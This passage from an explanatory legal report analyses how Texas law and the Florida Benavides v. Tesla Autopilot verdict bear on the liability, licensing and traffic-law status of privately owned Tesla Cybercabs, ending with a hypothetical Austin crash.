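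NHTSA (2025) opened another audit of Tesla, AQ25002, after it noticed that the company had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened. Most of those reports were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla blamed a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA then sent Tesla a list of the reports that might have been late and said it would examine what the company had done to prevent further delays.

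NHTSA publishes data from the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold some details, including their description of what happened. In its filing on a fatal Model Y crash in Missouri, Tesla disclosed that driver assistance was engaged but redacted other information, according to *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026). After a Cybercab crash, the federal data could probably confirm that the system was driving, but the owner would already know that because the car has no steering wheel. To find out why it crashed, the owner or an injured person might have to obtain Tesla's records through a lawsuit.

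## Texas law on driverless vehicles and the treatment of personal use

An owner in Austin does not need a state permit to use a Cybercab for personal trips. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) authorizes companies to run driverless vehicles commercially, and since May 2026 doing so without authorization has been a crime. Privately owned cars in personal use still have to meet six conditions, and one of these probably makes the Cybercab's legality in Texas depend on the unresolved federal dispute.

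### From the 2017 statute to Senate Bill 2807

Texas passed its first law on driverless vehicles in 2017. The old text, available in Justia's *Section 545.454. Automated Motor Vehicle Operation* (2023), let a car drive itself on Texas highways with or without a person in it. The car had to be able to obey traffic law, carry a recording device, comply with federal law, and have Texas registration, title and insurance. Companies needed no permit, and state agencies and cities could not add their own rules.

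The legislature rewrote that law in 2025 through Senate Bill 2807, which began as a trucking bill. The sponsor's statement in the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis S.B. 2807* (2025) discusses safety technology for trucking companies that use independent contractors and does not mention driverless cars. The driverless provisions closely match those of a separate bill, SB 2425. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis S.B. 2425* describes the new permit as one for "commercial use" but does not explain where commercial use begins. Neither document would give a court much help in deciding what legislators meant by the term.

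SB 2807 took effect on 1 September 2025, but nobody had to comply until 90 days after TxDMV's rules came into force. Those rules, Chapter 220 of title 43 of the Texas Administrative Code, took effect on 27 February 2026, and enforcement began on 28 May. Tesla put the Cybercab into service in September, so the new law has applied to the car from the start.

### Conditions for every driverless vehicle

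The law applies to vehicles with Level 4 or Level 5 automation. In the current code, which the Texas Legislature publishes, section 545.455 allows such a vehicle to drive itself on a public road only if it meets these conditions:

- It can obey Texas traffic law.
- It has a recording device installed by the manufacturer.
- Its automated driving system complies with "applicable federal law, including federal motor vehicle safety standards".
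- If the system fails, the vehicle can reach a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable stop.
- It has Texas registration and title.
- It has the liability insurance or self-insurance that the law requires for its type and use.

These conditions apply to both a family's Cybercab and a robotaxi, but no Texas agency tests how well either drives. When a member of the public suggested requiring a driving test for driverless vehicles, TxDMV replied that it had no authority to do so.

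The condition about system failure is new. It requires the car to be able to stop, but not to leave the traffic lane first. A Cybercab that stopped in the middle of a street might therefore satisfy the condition, even though its owner could not move it.

### What a commercial operator must do

Anyone who uses a driverless vehicle to carry people or goods "in furtherance of a commercial enterprise" also needs a TxDMV authorization, unless a human driver is in the vehicle. Remote staff do not count as human drivers, because the statutory definition requires the driver to be in the vehicle.

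An authorization costs nothing and does not expire. The applicant or the manufacturer states in writing that the vehicles meet the six conditions, and TxDMV must approve an application that complies with its rules. Under TxDMV's *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025), the applicant lists each vehicle by identification number, year, make and model, and has 30 days to report any vehicle it adds. The City of Austin wanted applicants to disclose when a vehicle lacks manual controls, but TxDMV said it could not require this either.

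The Texas Department of Public Safety, the state police agency, must also have a plan for firefighters, police officers and ambulance crews who encounter the vehicle. The plan explains how to tow the vehicle, how to tell whether the automated system is engaged, and how to reach a support specialist, who must be available whenever the vehicle is operating.

TxDMV can immediately suspend an authorization if the company holding it doesn't keep its paperwork up to date, but must act more slowly when a vehicle drives dangerously. It must first determine that the vehicle is not in safe operational condition and that its operation has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. It then gives the company a reasonable time to fix the problem, and issues a decision only if the company doesn't fix it.

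The company has ten days to ask for a review, and TxDMV has another ten to complete it. A suspension or restriction takes effect only after that. If the company requests a hearing and the state does not hold one within 60 days of the final determination, the suspension ends automatically. When TxDMV suspects a safety problem, it can also demand updated documents within five days, but it must lift any resulting suspension promptly once it receives the documents.

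Operating commercially without an authorization or an emergency plan is a Class B misdemeanor. An individual can get up to 180 days in jail and a $2,000 fine, and a company can be fined up to $10,000. Each day counts as a separate offense.

### The personal-use exception

TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the agency's main page on the subject, states, "Individually owned vehicles, operated for personal use, do not require an authorization." The statute does not state this exception directly, but its permit requirement covers only commercial transport. Neither the statute nor Chapter 220 defines "personal use" or "commercial enterprise". TxDMV's reading does not bind a court, but the statute's text supports it.

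TxDMV's *Senate Bill 2807 (89R) Law Enforcement Information Sheet* (2026) goes too far in telling police officers that the bill's requirements "do not apply to personal use". This probably refers to the commercial requirements listed just before it. But besides the permit and the emergency plan, that list includes insurance, registration and the recording device, which the statute requires of every driverless vehicle. An officer who took the sheet literally might excuse an owner from something the law requires.

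The owner of a Cybercab in personal use does not have to obtain an authorization, list the car with TxDMV or make sure the state has an emergency plan. The Class B offense does not apply, and TxDMV cannot suspend or restrict the car, because that power covers only vehicles operating under an authorization. The complaint process that TxDMV (2026) opened in May is for commercially operated vehicles. Someone who saw a private Cybercab run a red light would have to call the police, who can enforce traffic law against any car.

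Tesla needs an emergency plan for its own Cybercabs, so Texas firefighters should already have instructions for towing the model. But Texas law does not require anyone to keep a support specialist available for private cars. Owners get remote support through a subscription, which Tesla can change.

The loss of TxDMV's safety power is harder to defend. If a software fault made Cybercabs drive dangerously, TxDMV could suspend Tesla's fleet but could not order any private Cybercabs with the same fault off the road. It would have to rely on Tesla to disable them, on NHTSA to pursue a recall, or on police officers to stop them one at a time. This matters little while Tesla is selling "a few" cars, but would matter much more if private owners had thousands.

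An owner whose car fails one of the six conditions still breaks the law. Under the Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code Chapter 542. General Provisions*, violating the traffic code is a misdemeanor punishable by a fine of $1 to $200 unless another penalty applies.

### Does Tesla operate the car commercially?

Someone could argue that the exception does not cover the Cybercab because Tesla operates every Cybercab as a business. TechSpot reports that an owner's car won't move without the $299 monthly subscription. Tesla's software drives the car, and the company decides where it may go. The police sheet defines the operator as whoever "causes the Automated Driving System to engage", and Tesla arguably does this by keeping the subscription active.

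The statute also does not require a fare. Federal trucking rules use almost the same phrase, "in the furtherance of a commercial enterprise", to describe businesses that carry their own people and do not sell rides to the public. Texas courts need not follow the federal usage, but it suggests transport can be commercial even if no passenger pays.

Still, the argument probably fails for ordinary personal trips. The phrase concerns the purpose of the transport, and a ride to the dentist serves the owner's purpose. Tesla collects the same $299 a month however many trips the car makes. The person who causes the system to engage is also more naturally the one who requests the trip.

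The argument would also leave almost no vehicles in TxDMV's exception for individually owned vehicles in personal use. Most makers of driverless cars will probably charge for updates, maps or remote support, and under this argument those payments would make every trip commercial.

Two other points favor Tesla. First, the legislature deleted wording from the 2017 law that would have better supported the argument against Tesla. That wording treated "the owner of the automated driving system" as the operator for traffic purposes, and Tesla normally licenses its software and keeps ownership of it. Second, unauthorized operation is a crime, and in *State v. Johnson* (2007) the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals held that courts should read offenses outside the Penal Code strictly and resolve doubts in favor of the accused.

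No court or agency appears to have ruled on this question. The answer could change if Tesla began using customers' cars for its own business, such as moving parts between service centers.

Tesla could avoid the issue by adding customers' cars to its own authorization. Chapter 220 does not require an applicant to own the vehicles it lists, and adding them would be free. TxDMV would then have its usual safety powers over those cars. But traffic tickets would go to Tesla, which is one reason the company might choose not to add them.

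### Four trips

The table classifies four uses of a privately owned Cybercab under state law. Tesla's purchase agreement separately limits lending and paid work.

| Trip | TxDMV authorization | Who gets a traffic ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Owner rides to work | Not needed | Owner |
| Empty car fetches a relative | Not needed | Owner |
| Car makes a paid delivery | Needed | Authorization holder, or the owner if there is none |
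| Car carries a paying passenger on Tesla's network | Needed | Authorization holder, presumably Tesla |

Commuting is personal in the ordinary sense, because employees get themselves to work. Travel during the working day is less clear. Read literally, the statute would require an authorization for a self-employed plumber who rides to a customer's house with a box of tools, because the plumber is transporting property and the trip furthers a business. TxDMV has not said publicly whether it would require one. When Austin asked whether companies needed an authorization just to test vehicles and map roads, the agency replied that it depended on the facts.

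Sending an empty car to pick up a relative is the easier case. Texas expressly allows a driverless vehicle to operate with nobody in it. The car carries no passengers or property on the way there, and on the way back it carries a passenger for a family reason.

For a paid delivery, the owner would probably be the operator, since the owner sends the car. A private person can apply for an authorization, because TxDMV's form accepts sole proprietors. The emergency plan would be difficult, because an individual has no support specialist. But the applicant only has to certify that the Department of Public Safety has a plan, so an owner might be able to use Tesla's if the company agreed to provide the support.

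Rides on Tesla's network are subject to additional rules for ride-hailing companies. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* lets such a company use driverless vehicles that it owns or that operate "under a contract with the company". That wording can cover customers' cars, which Tesla has suggested could join its network in 2027. The bill also exempts driverless vehicles from a rule that ride-hailing cars must have four doors.

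Police would have trouble knowing whom to ticket if a car alternated between private trips and paid rides. Tickets go to the authorization holder only if the vehicle "is operating under an authorization" at the time. An officer who looked up the car would find it on Tesla's list even if the owner was using it to buy groceries. Tesla and the owner might then each say the other should have received the ticket.

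### Who is responsible for traffic violations

Under section 545.454, the automated driving system is the vehicle's operator whenever it is engaged. Software cannot pay a fine, so if the car has no authorization, the police must give any ticket to its owner. If a private Cybercab sped past a school, the owner would get the ticket, even if they were at home and could not slow the car down.

Owners would have trouble passing the ticket on to Tesla. The 2017 law used the definition of "owner" from the vehicle registration statute, which includes anyone with the legal right to control a vehicle. SB 2807 removed that definition. The general definition in Texas traffic law depends on title or a property interest, which suggests that the buyer is the owner.

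But the statute determines only who receives the ticket, and it is less clear that the recipient is guilty. A person ordinarily commits a traffic offense by doing what the law prohibits, but here the software did the driving. Under section 542.302, an owner also commits an offense by requiring the operator to break the law or "knowingly" permitting it. An owner surprised by a speeding car has done neither, though it would be easier to convict one who had repeatedly watched the car speed on the same route and kept sending it there.

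A prosecutor could reply that the ticket rule would achieve little if owners could escape every fine this way. No Texas court appears to have decided the question, and few owners will want to hire a lawyer over a fine that is usually $200 or less.

The 2017 law identified an operator "solely" to assess compliance with traffic law. SB 2807 replaced "solely" with "including", so the software may now count as the operator for other purposes, perhaps injury claims.

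After a collision, the vehicle or a person acting on its behalf must follow the state's crash rules, which include stopping, giving information to the others involved and helping anyone who is hurt. The statute does not specify who must do this for an empty private car. In practice it would have to be Tesla's support staff, because the owner might not know about the crash.

### Unlicensed, drunk and child passengers

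An unlicensed adult may ride alone because Section 545.454 removes the need for a licensed driver while the automated system is engaged. Under the section reproduced in FindLaw's *Permitting Unauthorized Person to Drive* (2024), an owner may not knowingly let an unlicensed person operate their car. Texas also has an offense, described in Public.Law's *Tex. Transp. Code Section 705.001*, that covers lending a car to someone whose license is suspended over drunk driving. Both offenses require the other person to operate the car, which a Cybercab passenger does not do. A blind person, or someone who has lost a license, could therefore use the car under state law.

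A drunk adult can probably ride alone too, but this is less certain. The Penal Code makes it an offense to operate a vehicle while intoxicated but does not define "operating." In *Denton v. State* (1995), the Court of Criminal Appeals asked whether the defendant had acted to affect the vehicle's functioning in a way that would enable its use. A drunk passenger who chooses a destination and starts the trip arguably meets that test.

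The passenger has the better argument. Section 545.454 makes the software the operator, and the definition of the driving task excludes "determining destinations". A Cybercab also has no steering wheel or pedals for a passenger to misuse, and it would be odd to punish people for choosing a safer way home from a bar. However, no court appears to have ruled that the driverless vehicle law controls the meaning of "operating" in the Penal Code.

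Texas prohibits people in a car on a public highway from having an open container of alcohol, even if they are not driving. An exception covers passengers in vehicles "designed, maintained, or used primarily" to carry people for compensation, such as taxis, and should protect a robotaxi passenger. The owner of a private Cybercab could argue that the exception applies because Tesla designed the car as a taxi, but a judge might reject that argument.

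Texas's driverless vehicle law sets no minimum age for riding alone, but other laws restrict when parents can send a child unaccompanied. The Penal Code makes it an offense to leave a child under seven in a vehicle for more than five minutes without someone aged 14 or older. Sending a six-year-old across Austin alone would probably violate it. Parents of older children could still face charges under the state's child endangerment law if the circumstances were dangerous enough.

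Texas also requires a child seat for children under eight, unless they are taller than 4 feet 9 inches. The duty falls on the person who operates the car, and in a Cybercab the operator is software. Police might ticket the owner, who could argue that they did not operate the car. The child-seat rule exempts people operating vehicles that carry passengers for hire, so it is stricter for a private Cybercab than for a robotaxi. Passengers aged 15 or older are responsible for fastening their own seat belts.

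### How the federal dispute affects Texas owners

Because the Texas statute requires compliance with federal law, NHTSA's audit of the Cybercab also matters in Texas. If Tesla was wrong to certify the car, using it on Texas roads may be unlawful, even for someone who bought it in good faith.

The statute requires "an automated driving system in compliance with applicable federal law", so an owner could argue that only the system has to comply. On that reading, a missing mirror or brake pedal would not break the Texas requirement, because it is a fault in the car's equipment and not necessarily in its software.

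No federal motor vehicle safety standard yet specifically governs automated driving systems. If the condition covered only the system, its reference to those standards would have little effect. Courts usually try to give every part of a statute some effect, so a Texas court would probably require the whole car to meet the standards. The brake rule may be relevant even if the condition covers only the system, because it regulates how the brakes are activated, and in a Cybercab the automated system activates them.

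On the broader reading, Texas law would be stricter for owners than federal law. The federal sales ban stops applying after a good-faith purchase, and owners can generally keep using a noncompliant car, but the Texas condition has no exception for earlier buyers. If NHTSA found the Cybercab noncompliant but excused Tesla from a recall because the fault was inconsequential, the car still would not meet the federal standards. A federal exemption that covered existing cars would help owners more, because an exempt car complies with federal law as a whole.

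A finding of noncompliance would affect Tesla's fleet sooner than private cars. To get its authorization, Tesla or a representative had to state in writing that each vehicle met the federal condition. If NHTSA found otherwise, Tesla would probably have to update that statement within 30 days, and TxDMV could demand a new one within five days. TxDMV could suspend the authorization immediately if Tesla did not respond.

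Private owners make no such statement, so enforcement would depend on police officers and local courts. An officer at the roadside cannot settle whether the Cybercab needs a brake pedal, and is unlikely to try while NHTSA is still considering the question. For now the condition poses little practical risk to owners. That risk would grow after a federal finding, because owners could no longer easily claim ignorance.

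### State equipment rules

Several of Texas's own vehicle equipment rules assume a human driver. The Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code Chapter 547. Vehicle Equipment* requires operator-controlled windshield wipers and a mirror that shows the operator at least 200 feet of road behind the car. It also restricts video screens visible from the operator's seat while the car is moving.

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3026* (2021) created section 547.618, which applies to vehicles designed for an automated system to drive on every trip. The section exempts them from state equipment rules that support a human driver and "are not relevant for an automated driving system". Counsel Stack's *Equipment Required for Certain Automated Motor Vehicles* (2026) shows that the section remains in the code.

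A car is exempt from a rule only if the rule meets both parts of that test. The mirror rule clearly does, because cameras do not use mirrors. The limit on video screens does too, because the Cybercab has no driver to distract. The wiper rule is slightly less clear. The software does not need a person to operate the wipers, but a clean windshield might matter if the car has a camera behind the glass. Headlights and brake lights stay mandatory because they help other people see the car and react to it.

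The exemption could be in doubt if a Cybercab had a temporary steering wheel and pedals, since a person might then be able to drive it on some trips. The exemption also has no effect on federal law, so Texas can excuse the car from the state's mirror rule but not from the federal one.

Section 547.618 creates an exemption from state rules like the one Tesla probably claims the federal standards already contain. Texas legislators evidently thought they needed to write that exemption into the law. This doesn't help Tesla, though it is weak evidence about how to read a federal regulation.

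Owners remain responsible for the car's condition. Section 547.004 makes it an offense for an owner to knowingly let "another" operate a vehicle that is unsafe enough to endanger a person. This could apply to an owner who sent the car out with bald tires, although the owner could argue that software is not "another" person.

### What Austin and other cities can do

Texas cities cannot close the gaps that the personal-use exception leaves. Section 545.452 bars them from regulating how driverless vehicles operate, by franchise or any other rule. The ban covers both private and commercial vehicles. Austin, for example, could not require Cybercab owners to register with the city or keep driverless cars away from schools when classes let out.

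SB 2807 gave state agencies more freedom to regulate by replacing the 2017 ban on additional state regulation with a ban on rules that discriminate against driverless vehicles or the people operating them. A special permit for private driverless cars would probably count as discrimination unless the legislature created it.

Cities can still enforce traffic laws and make ordinary traffic rules, such as those on parking, one-way streets and school crossings. A Cybercab has to obey these rules like any other car. But Texas does not let cities use automated cameras to enforce speed limits, so an officer would usually have to catch a speeding Cybercab in person. The owners of private roads, such as those in some gated communities, can also still restrict traffic on them.

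Austin and Dallas asked for more protections in TxDMV's rules. Austin wanted training for local emergency crews, a 24-hour contact, data on crashes and operating areas, and a sticker on each vehicle with its permit details. Dallas asked that companies submit their crash histories. TxDMV rejected these requests because the statute gave it no authority to grant them. It did accept one suggestion from Austin and confirmed that a company must report each vehicle it adds to its fleet.

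Even if TxDMV had accepted all of these proposals, they would have applied only to authorization holders. A city that wanted to know how many private Cybercabs were on its streets, or how often they crashed, would have to look in vehicle registrations, police reports and federal crash data.

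## Benavides v. Tesla: how a jury divided blame between a driver and the manufacturer

If a privately owned Cybercab killed someone, compensation could reach tens of millions of dollars, far more than any traffic fine, and a jury might have to decide how much of it Tesla owed. The closest example so far is *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida case about a Model S whose driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the blame to the driver and 33% to Tesla, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. Tesla has appealed.

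Tesla won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Finds Evidence That Tesla, Musk Knew About Autopilot Defect* (2023). In the first trial over a fatal crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury did not blame Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that *Benavides* was the first of these cases in which the victim was a third party. That made the case harder for Tesla, because a bystander has not misused the system or agreed to its risks.

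### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S on a dark two-lane road in Key Largo, a few miles from his home. Autopilot was steering and had limited the car to 45 mph. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph, which overrode Autopilot's limit but left the steering assistance on. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

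The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out most of the undisputed facts in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), issued about five weeks before the verdict. The Model S had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before the crash and showed a visual alert. At 62 mph the car covered about 150 feet in that time, and McGee was looking at the floor.

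McGee admitted he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at that speed. He told the 911 operator, "I wasn't looking." He testified that he had thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

In the three months the driver had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for not paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and turned Autopilot back on. On the night of the crash, it had already locked him out once, and one more warning chime would have locked him out again.

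### The claims and the evidence

Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate sued Tesla. McGee had already settled with them and was not a defendant at the trial, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

Bloom let two claims go to the jury, defective design and failure to warn. She dismissed a claim of defective manufacture because nothing suggested that McGee's car differed from Tesla's intended design, and a claim of negligent misrepresentation because the victims had not relied on anything Tesla said.

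In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) listed the three design faults that the plaintiffs had alleged:

- Drivers could use Autopilot on roads like Card Sound Road, although the owner's manual said its steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads.
- The car checked for hands on the steering wheel, which did not ensure that the driver was watching the road.
- Automatic emergency braking responded only to objects ahead in the car's own lane.

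The plaintiffs' experts, Alan Moore and Mary Cummings, argued that this design made drivers complacent. Before the trial, the plaintiffs pointed out that General Motors already limited its Super Cruise system to suitable roads. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates crashes, had recommended similar limits to six carmakers, including Tesla. The plaintiffs also cited public statements by Musk, who had called autonomous driving "basically a solved problem" in 2016, although there was no evidence McGee had heard them.

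Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He had his foot on the accelerator and his eyes off the road, and Tesla said no car in the world in 2019 would have stopped in those circumstances. Its expert tested 2019 cars from Mercedes, Subaru and Volvo. Bloom excluded his daytime tests at 25 mph because they were too different from the crash, but allowed his night tests at about 60 mph. The expert had switched off the cars' driver assistance for those tests, and Bloom left the jury to decide whether the comparison was fair.

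Tesla answered the failure-to-warn claim by pointing to its manual, which said that depending on the system could cause death. McGee had not read it. In Florida that would ordinarily defeat the claim, but Cummings testified that the electronic manual was hard to use, so Bloom let the jury decide whether Tesla was to blame for McGee's failure to read it. Messages on the car's screen also told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Bloom considered these instructions rather than warnings, because they did not mention the consequences of ignoring them.

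The 23 lockouts were probably the plaintiffs' best evidence, because Tesla's own system had repeatedly recorded McGee misusing it and had let him continue. Their case was weaker on causation, because both experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone and crashed even without Autopilot. Cummings knew of no study showing that Autopilot users did such things more often than other drivers.

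### What the jury awarded

On 1 August 2025, the jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025) divides this into $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla owes only 33% of these compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for the harm.

| | Full loss | McGee's 67% | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | $59,000,000 | $39,530,000 | $19,470,000 |
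| Angulo | $70,000,000 | $46,900,000 | $23,100,000 |
| Total | $129,000,000 | $86,430,000 | $42,570,000 |

The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct. This brings the judgment against Tesla to $242,570,000, a total also given in CarComplaints' *Benavides v. Tesla*. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* puts the verdict at $329 million because it includes McGee's share of the compensatory damages.

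Tesla could have paid much less. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs had offered to settle for $60 million and that Tesla refused.

### The appeal

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. She refused in a decision made public on 20 February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

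Business groups and state officials have supported Tesla. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the verdict punishes Tesla for adding one safety feature without adding several more, and that this will discourage innovation. It also warns that a car built to brake for objects outside its lane might brake for imaginary hazards and cause a rear-end collision. This engineering tradeoff is real, but it has no bearing on whether Tesla should have limited Autopilot to suitable roads, as General Motors had done with its own system.

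Punitive damages make up 82% of what Tesla owes and are the more vulnerable part of the judgment. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another fatal Autopilot crash. Federal courts usually follow a state's appeals courts on state law. Tesla calls the evidence in the two cases "materially identical". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that often sides with business, also argues that Florida law bars the award.

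Even if the Eleventh Circuit allows punitive damages, it could reduce them. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensatory damages. Tesla applies the cap to its own $42.57 million share, while the plaintiffs apply it to the full $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million. The parties also agreed to a cap before trial, but Michigan Public (2025) reported that they disagree about whether it is based on Tesla's share or the full amount. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits the punitive damages to the amount of its compensatory share.

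| Possible result, before interest | Compensatory | Punitive | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment stands | $42.57 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.57 million | None | $42.57 million |

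The court could also reject the finding that Tesla was liable, or order a new trial. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least apply the three-to-one cap, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). Electrek reports that a Florida Senate bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee on 13 March 2026, though its sponsor can introduce it again.

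In August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending. Outside groups had filed their briefs in July, so a decision by early December would have been unusually quick.

### What changes when nobody can drive

Autopilot, like Full Self-Driving (Supervised), only assists a driver. Both sides in *Benavides* accepted that the person at the wheel is responsible for driving safely, and most of Tesla's defense depended on that. In a Cybercab crash, Tesla would have no driver like McGee to blame, because a passenger who looks away from the road to find a phone isn't neglecting any duty to drive.

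Tesla would not have to pay for every Cybercab crash. A jury could still blame another motorist, or an owner who had ignored a warning about a dirty camera. The injured person would ordinarily also have to prove that the car was defective, since even a well-designed car can crash. But if a jury blamed only Tesla for losses as large as those in *Benavides*, the company would owe the full $129 million in compensatory damages, instead of the $42.57 million share assigned to it in that case.

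The complaint about emergency braking would be the most useful of the three to someone hurt by a Cybercab. Tesla could point out that the Model S's braking system was not designed for a vehicle parked across the end of the road, and that McGee was pressing the accelerator. Neither defense would work for a Cybercab, which is supposed to avoid parked vehicles on its own and has no accelerator.

The argument about where drivers could use Autopilot would also be stronger in a Cybercab case. McGee used Autopilot on a road where the manual advised against it. Tesla chooses where a Cybercab may go, so an injured person could argue that the company had allowed the car on a road its software could not handle. The complaint about monitoring the driver would disappear, because a Cybercab has no driver.

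Tesla would also have more trouble arguing that its design was as good as any available. Florida law measures a design against the technology that existed when the manufacturer made the car. A plaintiff suing over a 2026 Cybercab could compare its cameras with the systems of Waymo and Zoox, which add radar and lidar, but would still have to show that the added sensors would probably have prevented the crash.

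Florida courts also consider whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Tesla could say that it had told Model S owners to watch the road, but it sells the Cybercab as a car that drives itself. A plaintiff could therefore more easily argue that consumers expect it to avoid a parked SUV, although Texas courts use a different test for defective design. Warnings would matter less because a passenger can do little about a hazard once the car is moving, but Tesla might still need to warn owners about conditions in which they should not start a trip.

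The cause of a Cybercab crash could be harder to prove than the cause of the crash in *Benavides*, because there would be no driver to explain what happened and Tesla would hold most of the useful data. In *Benavides*, Cummings could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the Model S's emergency braking or the braking system had failed on its own. The two sides also fought over the car's data. Tesla says Bloom found that it had not withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith, but she still let the jury hear how the company had handled the car's records.

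Punitive damages in a Cybercab case would require new evidence, because what Tesla knew about inattentive Autopilot users is weak evidence that it ignored a danger in the Cybercab. Earlier complaints about the fault at issue, such as speeding in school zones, would be more relevant if Tesla had received them and done nothing.

### The verdict's weight in Texas

Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggests that Tesla should take the verdict as a warning that blaming the driver may not persuade juries. The verdict might therefore make Tesla more willing to settle, but it does not bind Texas courts, because it decides only the dispute between the parties. Bloom applied Florida law, and even an Eleventh Circuit ruling would not bind courts in Texas, which is in a different federal circuit. A Texas judge could still find her reasoning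 persuasive, for example on whether a crash can have more than one legal cause.

The case would be more directly relevant to a crash in one of the Florida cities on Tesla's map, because Florida law would ordinarily apply there.

The best-known settlement over a car with no human driver came before *Benavides*. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise settled with her for $8 million to $12 million, according to news reports in 2024. It is unclear whether any lawsuit over a driverless-car crash led to a ruling on fault or a public settlement in 2025 or 2026.

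Cruise owned and ran its robotaxi, so what a private owner might owe was not at issue in the settlement. No court can decide that question for the Cybercab until after the first private delivery.

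## A hypothetical crash: how Texas courts would divide responsibility

Suppose an Austin resident owns a Cybercab and is riding in it with a friend. A motorist in the next lane cuts in front of them without looking. The Cybercab swerves and hits a pedestrian waiting at the curb. That morning, the owner had dismissed a message in Tesla's app about a dirty camera. (The example assumes that the car sends such messages.) The pedestrian's losses come to $1 million: $600,000 in medical bills and lost earnings, and $400,000 for pain and other harm without a market price.

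The pedestrian has no contract with Tesla and can sue in court. If the pedestrian lives in Texas, the case would probably stay in state court, unlike *Benavides*. Federal courts hear injury claims under state law mainly when the two sides come from different states, and Tesla is a Texas corporation headquartered in Austin.

Senate Bill 2807 makes the software the car's operator, but it doesn't settle who must compensate an injured person. Muller reported that it was unclear how Tesla and the owner would share liability after a crash. A Texas court would have to decide that under the state's ordinary rules on negligence and defective products.

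### The owner

A negligence claim in Texas requires a legal duty, a breach of that duty, and harm that the breach proximately caused. Proximate cause means the harm would not have happened without the breach and an ordinary person should have foreseen a danger of that kind.

In Texas, a car's owner usually isn't liable for a crash that happened while someone else was driving. The owner may be liable if the driver was an employee on the job, or if the owner was also careless. In Florida, an owner who lets someone else drive is generally liable for that person's negligence, but Texas courts have not adopted that rule.

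The usual claim against a Texan who lends out a car is negligent entrustment. In *Goodyear Tire & Rubber v. Mayes* (2007), the Texas Supreme Court required proof that the owner entrusted the car to an unlicensed, incompetent or reckless driver, that the owner knew or should have known this, and that the driver's negligence caused the crash. A Cybercab owner leaves the driving to software that Tesla chose and that needs no license. The pedestrian could call the software an incompetent driver, but would have to show that the owner had reason to think so. An owner who had seen the car run the same stop sign four times might have had reason. Reading about NHTSA's audit would not be reason enough, because the audit covers the car's equipment rather than its driving.

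An ordinary negligence claim over something the owner did, or failed to do, is more likely to succeed. The table gives some examples.

| What the owner did | Why it could count | How the owner might answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed a dirty-camera message | Knew the car might not see properly | Tesla should have kept the car parked |
| Covered a camera with film or a sticker | Created the danger | The software should detect a blocked camera |
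| Ignored a recall that needed a service visit | Had notice of a specific fault | The fault had nothing to do with this crash |
| Kept using a route where the car often made the same error | Knew of the danger | Tesla sets the map and had the same data |
| Blocked software updates | Kept a known fault in the car | The update would not have changed the outcome |

Causation matters in every row. If the dirty camera faced backward and the pedestrian was in front of the car, dismissing the message was careless but probably did not contribute to the crash. If the camera covered the curb, a jury could reasonably blame the owner for part of the crash. The owner could argue that Tesla should have kept the car parked. That argument should reduce the owner's share, but a Texas jury could still blame both the owner and Tesla.

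### The passenger and the other motorist

The friend is the least likely of the people involved to owe anything. A passenger ordinarily has no duty to control a car that someone else is driving, and the Cybercab's stop button only signals the software to pull over. Failing to press it in the second before a swerve would hardly be negligent. A passenger who caused the danger, for instance by opening the door into a cyclist, could be liable. Ignoring Tesla's published safety instructions for riders could also count against a passenger, although Tesla wrote them for robotaxi customers.

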